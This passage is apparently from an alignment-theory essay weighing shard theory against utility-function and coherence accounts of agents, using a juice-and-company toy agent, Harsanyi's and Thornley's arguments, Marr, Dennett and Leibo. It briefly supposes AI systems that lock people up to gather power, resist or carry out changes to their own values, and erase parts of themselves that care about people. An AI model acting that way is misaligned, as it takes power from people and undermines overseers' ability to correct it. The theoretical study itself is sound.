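The person questioning Turner asked why the agent wouldn't adopt an explicit utility function, since this would protect it in unforeseen situations and make it easier to merge with similar agents. The questioner also worried that shards aren't necessarily smart and might choose a bad function. Suppose an agent that also values sleep writes down juices + 1.5 × hours, leaving out sleep because nobody has ever offered it juice in exchange for sleep. If somebody then makes that offer, the new function would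 let the agent trade away all its sleep, whereas its old sleep shard would have weighed against the trade. Turner's safeguard works only for consequences the agent foresees.

Two of the questioner's other worries remain even if the agent chooses its utility function well. A function that satisfies the agent's own shards may still be bad for humans. Competition could also push agents to become more like optimizers before they are ready, much as people find it hard to stop their own AI arms race.

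Turner's story also requires something inside the agent that can compare policies and foresee their results, though he and Pope had written that most shards are about as sophisticated as a thermostat. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Richard Ngo objects to treating shards as merely collections of smaller shards. He sees the point of talking about shards as describing a gradual transition from heuristics to agents, and explaining how simple heuristics combine into agents that pursue consequences. Without that explanation, we know why a settlement might benefit the shards, but not whether anything in the agent could make one.

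### A pill that makes you a utility maximizer

The 2023 LessWrong post that used the name "strong coherence" argued that agents with contextual values would refuse to reform in this way. It asked readers whether they would take a pill that turned them into maximizers of a single fixed utility function over states, and its author said they certainly would not. If human values are complicated and easy to damage, a fixed function would leave out most of what a person cares about. The post expected other such agents to refuse for the same reason, and concluded that intelligent systems don't converge on strong coherence.

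A commenter replied that parts of a mind that cooperate get more done than parts that interfere with each other, so a little coherence should spread. The author answered that shards have different weights in different contexts, so even cooperating shards wouldn't add up to one fixed utility function. But the author also said they would gladly take a pill to weaken a desire that kept interfering with values they endorsed more. The commenter saw this as already a step toward coherence and asked where a long series of such pills would lead.

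The author seems right to refuse the original pill, since it would impose a function that the person hasn't examined. This doesn't refute Turner, whose agents also reject such functions. The disagreement narrows further if the function can include context. A person who enjoys music more at concerts than in the car can become consistent without giving that up, because music at a concert and music in the car can be different outcomes. Reflection may remove only the differences in weights that the person, on thinking it over, doesn't want.

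Some preferences might also disappear when an agent builds a successor. One critic of Byrnes argued that an AI that dislikes committing murder itself won't necessarily build a successor with the same dislike, whereas one that wants more people to live will want its successor to want that too. Another participant replied that someone who truly values integrity, if told to build a trustworthy successor, would try to give it integrity as well. The critic agreed that such instructions could be enough.

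Byrnes adds that an agent can have reason to pass a preference on to its successors even if the preference isn't about the distant future. An AI system that only wants you to have power in the end might lock you up, gather power for itself and hand it over later. One that wants you to keep power throughout would have to leave you in charge, and it has just as much reason to want a successor that does the same. A stable agent could therefore care about the whole history, not only how it ends.

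### Are smarter beings more coherent?

A 2023 survey by AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggests that these pressures may not be strong. If they were, we might expect more intelligent agents to be more coherent. He asked experts about the intelligence and coherence of various animals, AI models and organizations, and the more intelligent they judged something to be, the less coherent they tended to find it. A single ant was near the less intelligent, more coherent end of the scale, and a human was near the other.

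The survey measured opinions, though, and the experts may have confused coherence with simplicity. An ant's goal of feeding its queen is easy to state, but the ant may stop pursuing it if we move the ant somewhere else. A person who wants to reach another city can take the train when the road is closed. Everything that person wants is much harder to summarize, but that doesn't make their wants inconsistent. An agent with fixed weights on twenty goods is coherent, yet it would take longer to describe than the two-shard agent.

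Sohl-Dickstein also suggested more precise ways to measure coherence: for AI models, how robust their behavior is when the environment changes; for animals, how much of their effort goes into survival; and for organizations, how much of their effort goes into their stated mission. A critic pointed out that these don't measure the same thing. Humans would do very well on the robustness measure and badly on the survival measure. The survival measure also assumes that survival is the goal, so someone who neglects their health to paint would count as incoherent, however consistently they put painting first.

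The survey is therefore weak evidence against a trend toward coherence. Tests of language models are also inconclusive, since larger models make more consistent choices in some tests but not in others.

### If the shards settled on weights

If an agent combines its shards' preferences into a single set of preferences, and the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem hold, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the shards' utilities, with fixed weights. One of those conditions is that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever all its shards are. If the agent also prefers any option that is better for one shard and no worse for the others, all the weights are positive.

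An example shows why it has to be a sum. Let the juice shard's utility be the number of juices and the friend shard's the number of hours. The agent can have 2 juices and 2 hours for certain, or flip a coin between 4 juices with no company and 4 hours with no juice. Each shard expects 2 units either way, so both are indifferent. The agent must be indifferent too, which means that

U(2, 2) = ½ × U(4, 0) + ½ × U(0, 4)

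Combining the shards by multiplying juices by hours fails, because the certain option would score 4 and both results of the coin flip would score 0. The same test applies to every other lottery between bundles, and only weighted sums pass it in every case.

The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. Using the kitchen weights everywhere, the park weights everywhere, or 1.5 juices per hour would all satisfy it. We can't just give the shards equal weights, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If we measured company in half-hours, the friend shard's numbers would double, and company would then count twice as much under equal weights. Something else has to set the exchange rate, such as each shard's strength when the agent makes the settlement.

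The theorem's assumptions could also fail. A grabbing reflex has no preferences over lotteries, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also requires the shards to agree on probabilities, which is plausible if they all use the same world model.

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem on grounds of fairness. Suppose a free afternoon can go to either the juice shard or the friend shard, which have equal weight and would gain equally from it. A weighted sum assigns the same value to giving the friend shard the afternoon as to flipping a coin for it. Someone who strictly prefers the coin, because it gives both sides a chance, violates the independence axiom. This objection has some force when the two sides are people, but less when they are influences inside one agent, unless a shard that never prevails would disrupt the agent's other plans.

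### If every shard had a veto

In the 2019 essay "Why Subagents?", alignment researcher John Wentworth considered agents made of parts, each with its own utility function, that make a change only if no part objects. If the two-shard agent worked like this, it would turn down both the trader's offers. The friend shard would veto selling the hour in the kitchen, and the juice shard would veto buying one in the park. The agent would lose nothing, even though it has no exchange rate between juice and company.

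The agent's preferences are incomplete, meaning that it can't rank every pair of options, so no single utility function represents them. Suppose X offers 3 juices and 1 hour, and Y offers 1 juice and 2 hours. The agent has no preference between them, because the juice shard prefers X and the other shard prefers Y. If we reduce X to 2.5 juices and 1 hour, the agent still has no preference between the result and Y. If the agent were indifferent in both cases, X and the reduced X would each be exactly as good as Y, and so as good as each other. But both shards rank X at least as high as the reduced version, and the juice shard strictly prefers X.

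Philosopher Elliott Thornley calls such a case a preferential gap. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have a preferential gap.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley disputes the claim that agents must maximize expected utility or else risk a sure loss. He reviews the theorems cited for this claim and finds that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments, which show that inconsistent probabilities can lead someone to accept bets that are certain to lose money, concern beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem shows that for certain policies, no alternative is better in every respect, but it assumes that preferences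 are complete and transitive.

The remaining concern is money pumps. Suppose an agent with the veto shards' preferences is free to swap whenever it has no preference between two options. It swaps X for Y, then swaps Y for X with half a juice less, so it ends up half a juice worse off. But it didn't have to make both swaps, and Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss. Under this rule, the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. Having given up X, it refuses the reduced X and keeps Y.

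This rule could make the agent act against its own preferences only by ruling out the best remaining option and leaving something worse. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, anything worse than the ruled-out option is also worse than what the agent turned down earlier, so every remaining option would be worse than what it gave up. An agent that knew which offers were coming and could predict its own choices would never have got into that position. Thornley therefore concludes that avoiding sure losses gives advanced agents little reason to have complete preferences. He adds that the most careful money pump arguments for the other three axioms, in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness.

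A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong and said that Thornley would need a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of deriving sure losses, but left the details to others. A more specific question is whether an agent that follows Thornley's rule has in effect changed its preferences. Once it has given up X, it behaves as if Y were better than a reduced version of X. But if it had started with Y, it might have swapped Y for the reduced X. No fixed ranking of the bundles accounts for both choices. A utility function over histories does, but such a function can account for the choices of any deterministic agent.

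Vetoes can make an agent miss good deals, which is a better reason to doubt that they would last. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent is offered 5 juices in exchange for 1 hour or 5 hours in exchange for 1 juice. With vetoes, it refuses either offer and gains nothing. If it committed in advance to accepting either one, it would gain 2 juices and 2 hours on average, since half of 5 minus half of 1 is 2. Both shards therefore expect to do better under the commitment, and an agent that valued an hour at exactly one juice would also accept either offer.

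Wentworth and David Lorell made an argument of this kind in 2023, when they reconsidered whether agents made of vetoing parts would stay that way. The argument gives such agents a reason to move toward complete preferences even when nobody can inflict a sure loss on them. But the agent has to be able to keep the commitment after the coin lands, even if one of its shards would then rather back out. It also has to expect enough such offers to make the commitment worthwhile. Both may be difficult for an agent whose shards are active at different times, because the shard that would lose from a deal could be the only one active when the offer arrives.

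## Are shards and utility functions rival theories or descriptions at different levels?

Shards and utility functions can be rival theories or descriptions at different levels, depending on the utility function. A utility function with a single exchange rate between juice and company is a rival to the two-shard agent's weights, because it leads to a different choice in one of the rooms. A context-indexed utility function can describe exactly the choices that the shards produce, so it may just summarize the shards' behavior.

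### What the agent computes, and how

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) discusses his example of an adding machine. At the computational level, the machine adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it represents the numbers in some notation, such as Arabic, Roman or binary, and follows a series of steps to add them. At the implementation level, physical parts carry out those steps. Different algorithms can perform the same computation. Marr's *Representing Visual Information* mentions the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies and can be calculated with a fast algorithm on a computer or with an arrangement of coherent light.

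On the levels view, a utility function describes which choices an agent makes, and shards describe how the agent produces them. The two-shard agent could compare plans by adding up its two shards' bids. It could also look up the room's exchange rate between hours and juice in a table and check whether the extra hours are worth the juice it gives up. Both procedures produce the same choices, and either could run on neurons or on chips.

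Marr also expected a computational theory to explain why the system computes this function and not another. Bechtel and Shagrir's example is a brain circuit that integrates signals about the eye's velocity to produce signals about its position. Integration suits the task because position is the integral of velocity. For the two-shard agent, the corresponding explanation is that most of its juice rewards came in the kitchen. The 0/1 function, which gives 1 to whatever the agent does, fits the agent's behavior perfectly, but it is a poor theory at Marr's top level because it doesn't explain why the agent behaves that way.

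Theories at different levels can also contradict each other. If a machine answers 5 when we enter 2 + 2, it isn't adding, and a correct account of its gears will show that. Bechtel and Shagrir distinguish the function a system actually computes from the one it should compute. Marr wanted the first, whereas many Bayesian models of the mind describe ideal reasoning and assume that people come close to it. Saying that the two-shard agent maximizes juice + 1.5 × hours could be a claim about either. The agent doesn't actually compute this function, because it takes Y in the park, where the function favors X. If the claim is that the agent should compute it, then taking Y is a mistake, and we need some reason to think the agent is aiming at this function, for example that it corrects itself when someone points out the mistake.

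Marr and Poggio's early paper *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* listed four levels of description and called them "nearly independent". In *Vision*, Marr (1982) asked whether they really are independent and answered "Not really". The algorithm depends on the hardware as well as the task. This matters for agents because a brain or network too small to compute some ranking of outcomes has to use a rougher method, and its choices will then differ from the ones that ranking favors.

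### Goals as a way to predict

MEG builds on Dennett's account of goals, which starts from prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behavior from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as designed, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

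We may adopt the intentional stance wherever it works. It works for people and chess computers, and to a modest extent for thermostats. An electrician even used it to explain to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning, which "wants" to find the best way to ground. Dennett also holds that any system whose behavior the stance predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs. In his view, whether a system has beliefs is an objective fact, but we can discover it only by adopting the stance.

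On this view, both accounts can easily be true. Attributing a goal to a network doesn't require finding the goal explicitly represented inside it, so a network full of shards could have goals in Dennett's sense. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*, Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts people by physics alone. An Earthling can foresee that someone who got out of a car to buy a bottle will get back in, and to the Martian this would look like magic. The pattern in the person's behavior is real, but one can know everything about the particles and still miss it.

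But each stance has limits. Dennett says we have to return to the physical stance to predict what an alarm clock filled with liquid helium will do. Similarly, someone who has watched the two-shard agent only in the kitchen needs to know something about how it works to predict what it will do in the park. One forum commenter suggested requiring that a description in terms of goals also predict behavior in new kinds of situation. Such a description would have to follow the real causes of the behavior closely, so the more we require of a predictive description, the closer it has to come to a mechanistic one.

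### Shards as a compressed utility function

David Udell, who wrote an overview of shard theory, thinks of shards as what a utility function looks like in a trained agent with limited computing power. A utility function in Udell's sense ranks all possible worlds, which is more than any brain could store. So the brain breaks the function into a few terms, losing some information. Each term is a shard, and it concerns something the brain can recognize, such as lollipops. If the shards negotiated perfectly, their joint behavior would resemble maximizing a blended utility function, but when they negotiate badly, a person may carefully avoid bars for weeks and then go on a binge.

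Storing fixed weights can take far less space than storing a full ranking of possible worlds. If twenty yes-or-no facts describe a world, there are about a million possible worlds to rank but only twenty weights to store, one for each fact. Those weights can't express that a picnic is good in dry weather and bad in the rain, but a picnic shard that is active only in dry weather can. On this view, context dependence is a compact way to store some of the detail in an agent's values, rather than a defect in them.

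Turner objected that a ranking of possible worlds assumes far too much. Coherence theorems require an agent to have consistent preferences over lotteries, but they don't specify whether the outcomes are states of the world, whole histories or something else. The two-shard agent has no single ranking of worlds that differ only in juice and company, so its shards can't be a compressed version of one. There is a ranking if the worlds also differ in where the agent made its choice, but we constructed it from the shards. Training also doesn't start with a complete ranking and then compress it. Udell's picture therefore explains well why a limited agent might have shards, but it doesn't explain where they come from.

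A 2022 forum post tries to unify the accounts in another way. It takes it as obvious that people's values are a mess of contradictory habits, and that people still all seem to be after roughly the same thing, something like flourishing. Shards explain the mess, but a slow competition between old habits doesn't easily explain how people can drop one almost overnight because of an argument, or convincingly fake a whole set of values under a totalitarian government. So the post adds a planner, which searches for plans that satisfy the weighted sum of the shards' preferences.

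On this view, the planner and the shards are both parts of the mechanism, so they are no longer descriptions at different levels. The view also leaves open what the planner maximizes. Many shards are habits, which the planner has to interpret before it can aim at anything. Someone who panics at the sight of spiders may decide that they value a world with fewer spiders, or that the panic is a nuisance they should train away. Both interpretations are reasonable, but they give the planner different goals. The planner also doesn't always control behavior, since people act out of habit much of the time.

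### $500 today or $505 tomorrow

Many people would take $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but would rather have $505 in 366 days than $500 in 365. The usual standard of rationality, which Callender calls the Standard Model, requires discounting the future at a constant rate. If a sweet tomorrow is worth half as much as a sweet today, a sweet in two days should be worth a quarter as much. No constant rate fits both choices about the money, because taking the $500 today implies a discount rate above 1% a day, while waiting the extra day for $505 next year implies a rate below 1%.

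A hyperbolic formula, like the one that fitted GPT-4o's choices about delayed money, does fit:

value = amount / (1 + k × days of delay)

Any k above 0.01 gives both choices, because one more day hardly matters when the money is a year away.

Pope and Turner reply that nothing inside the person has to compute a discount, and that it would be a mistake to infer the person's values from the formula. We can check this with an invented agent that has no discount rate. It values a dollar next year the same as a dollar tomorrow, but the thought of cash today activates a shard that adds as much pull as another $10. It takes the $500 today, because 510 is more than 505, and the $505 next year, because 505 is more than 500.

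Now suppose somebody offers it a choice between $110 today and $500 in a year. Even with the lowest k that fits its earlier choices, the formula gives the later payment a value of less than $108 today, so it predicts the agent will take the $110. But the agent waits, because 500 is far more than 120. Anyone who trusted the formula would think this agent hardly cares about next year.

There are other ways to produce the same choices. Axtell argues that hyperbolic discounting is a generic feature of human behavior and that one can interpret it in terms of "multiple selves" or "competing substructures". For example, an agent can discount without using a hyperbolic formula anywhere if it averages two valuations, one that halves with every day of delay and one that never changes. It values the $505 tomorrow at 505 × ¾, or about $379, so it takes the $500 today. When the payments are a year away,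 the impatient valuation is practically zero for both, so the agent follows the patient one and chooses the $505.

None of this refutes utility functions in general. A utility function that counts cash today as a different outcome from cash later would correctly predict the first agent's choice about the $110. But the example shows that a formula can fit every choice we have seen and still be wrong about both the mechanism and the next choice.

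### Four tests that separate them

Comparing the two-shard agent with a single-rate agent shows where the accounts compete. The single-rate agent values an hour at 1.5 juices, wherever the agent is. It always chooses X (3 juices and 1 hour) over Y (1 juice and 2 hours), because X is worth 4.5 juices to it and Y is worth 4.

| Test | Single-rate agent | Two-shard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Offer X or Y on a boat, which neither agent has seen before | Takes X | Depends on what the boat resembles |
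| Insert the internal signal for "kitchen" while the agent is in the park | Still takes X | Switches from Y to X |
| Reduce the chance that the choice will count | Keeps favoring X | May switch |
| Offer to delete the desire for juice | Refuses in both rooms | Refuses in the kitchen, accepts in the park |

On the boat, a galley with a fridge might activate the juice shard, and a sunny deck might activate the friend shard. If the boat resembles neither room, both shards may be so weak that something else controls what the agent does, such as a habit of wandering around. The single-rate agent pursues juice and company as hard as it did on land. It could still act strangely if it misjudged what each plan would bring, so experimenters would have to check that its expectations hadn't changed.

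An influence can also be constant across contexts without the agent having a single goal. A post in one forum debate describes a hypothetical AI system that has learned to be harmless. Harmlessness rules out some plans in every context, but the outcomes the system pursues depend on its instructions. A critic replied that a plan's harm happens in the future, so ruling out harmful plans amounts to preferring a future without harm. The two descriptions would imply different behavior if the system had no instructions. A filter on plans would give it nothing to do, while a preference about the future could lead it to take precautions against harm.

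Deleting the juice component does not distinguish the two accounts, because the agent stops seeking juice whether we delete a juice shard or the juice term in a utility function. Redirecting an agent, as researchers did with the maze network, is not enough either, because that may change only its beliefs. A better test is to alter the signal that indicates the agent's location without changing how much juice and company it expects. The two-shard agent then starts to apply its kitchen weights in the park, while the single-rate agent compares X and Y as before because it does not use that signal to compare them.

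Varying the chance that the choice counts separates the accounts better than raising the stakes by offering more of everything, since the hundredth juice may be worth less than the first to any agent. By the independence axiom, an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a 10% chance of X to a 10% chance of Y, if it gets the same thing the other 90% of the time. Real choices are noisy, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that models of human choice usually allow for this by assuming only approximate rationality. Suppose the single-rate agent takes X 73% of the time when the choice is certain to count. By MEG's formula for noisy choices, with β unchanged, it takes X about 52% of the time when the chance is 10%. As the chance falls, the agent's rate of choosing X approaches 50%, but it never starts to favor Y.

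The two-shard agent might switch to Y, because the thought that there will probably be no juice is part of its context and could weaken the juice shard more than the friend shard. If the juice weight in the kitchen falls from 2 to 0.4 while the friend weight stays at 1, Y wins by 2.4 to 2.2. Shard theory allows this switch but doesn't predict it, so a switch would be stronger evidence against the single-rate agent than a steady preference would be against shards.

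The last test concerns self-modification. Suppose each agent will choose between X and Y once in the kitchen and once in the park, and somebody first offers to delete its desire for juice. Without that desire, it would take Y both times. In the kitchen, the two-shard agent uses its kitchen weights to value its current choices at 7 + 4 = 11 and the new ones at 4 + 4 = 8, so it refuses. In the park, it uses its park weights to value them at 6 + 7 = 13 and 7 + 7 = 14, so it accepts. The single-rate agent's total would fall from 9 to 8, so it refuses in both places. As with Turner's yardstick, the two-shard agent's answer depends on where it is when it decides. One commenter feared that an AI system could erase a part of itself that cared about people in this way.

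An agent's refusal to let its values change does little to show whether it has shards or a utility function. Udell argued that shards explain why people avoid heroin, or a law school that would make them more selfish, because people foresee that these would strengthen a rival to their present values. But a critic pointed out that an agent with one fixed utility function would also avoid both, because it would do worse by that function if the function were replaced. The test distinguishes the two accounts only if the agent's answer varies with context. It also works only on agents that can predict their own later choices, which a collection of reflexes can't do.

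A context-indexed utility function can match the two-shard agent in all four tests, but only once we know the results. Before the boat trip, the function has no values for the boat, and before the signal experiment, we don't know whether to index it by the room the agent is in or the room its internal signal indicates.

### Can simplicity decide?

When two theories fit the same behavior, people often appeal to simplicity. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) make this appeal about human choice in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They propose that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text, without using a number for reward or utility. In effect, a person answers the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" If Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana, the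 likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana.

Leibo and colleagues think that both approaches are general enough to fit everything, and they don't argue that utility theories fit the facts worse. They show that their own theory, pattern completion, can predict whatever a utility theory predicts. Suppose the text in a person's mind says that the goal of a game is to maximize r, describes the current state and asks what the player does next. A sufficiently powerful pattern completer will continue with the move that maximizes r.

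They give two reasons to prefer their theory. First, both approaches need something like a language model to represent common sense, but the utility approach also needs the modeler to choose a reward function, which is notoriously hard to get right. They compare reward functions to the epicycles that Ptolemy added to keep an astronomical theory working. Second, utility theories start from preferences and have trouble explaining where they come from. On their theory, people who grow up with Mongolian folk music tend to like it because they infer from their memories that they are the kind of person who does.

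The imitation argument is correct, but the goal of maximizing r remains as a sentence in the person's mind, and a modeler still has to decide which sentence to put there. The imitation also works in the other direction, since the 0/1 function fits any pattern completer whose choices are deterministic. If each theory can reproduce the other's predictions, the ability to do so isn't evidence for either one.

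The first simplicity argument depends on what we want to explain. To explain the whole of human social life, any theory probably needs a large store of common sense, so leaving out the reward function makes the theory simpler. To explain the single-rate agent's choices between juice and company, one exchange rate is enough, and a language model would be far more complicated than necessary. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument by counting assumptions. Utility theories need a maximizing mechanism and a utility function for every context, while pattern completion needs only one mechanism. But that mechanism contains everything a person has absorbed from their culture, so counting it as one assumption greatly understates its size.

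The same paper makes a better argument, based on evidence from Hadza bow makers in Tanzania. They produce very effective bows, and an observer could describe them as solving an optimization problem. Yet expert makers were systematically unaware of some of the trade-offs in a bow's design, and most people in the study justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". We should expect this if the makers follow an inherited procedure, but not if they work out the best design from an accurate model of how bows behave. The findings are compatible with the as-if description but count against the mechanistic one, which could not have been shown by examining only the finished bows.

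The argument about the origin of preferences is also strong, though it counts only against utility functions that stay fixed. If someone prefers rock at one age and electronic music at another, we can make the function fit again by adding the person's age to the outcomes, but we can't use it to predict what they will like next. Shard theory and pattern completion are both meant to predict this, but they differ on how tastes form. Pope and Turner hold that a taste grows out of past reward, whereas Leibo and colleagues hold that familiarity can be enough. Evidence that people come to like music they often heard in the background, even when nothing rewarding happened while it played, would favor pattern completion over shards.

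Leibo and colleagues aim their 2024 theory mainly at Marr's algorithmic level, where shards also belong, so it competes more directly with shard theory than with a utility function that only summarizes choices. They say they judge a theory by its usefulness and don't claim to describe how people "really are". By that standard, a simpler theory may be more useful without being a better guide to what happens inside a person. Their account of memory offers more than simplicity, because an experiment could disprove it. It implies that erasing a memory will change behavior if the person still has to recall it, but not once practice has built it into the network.
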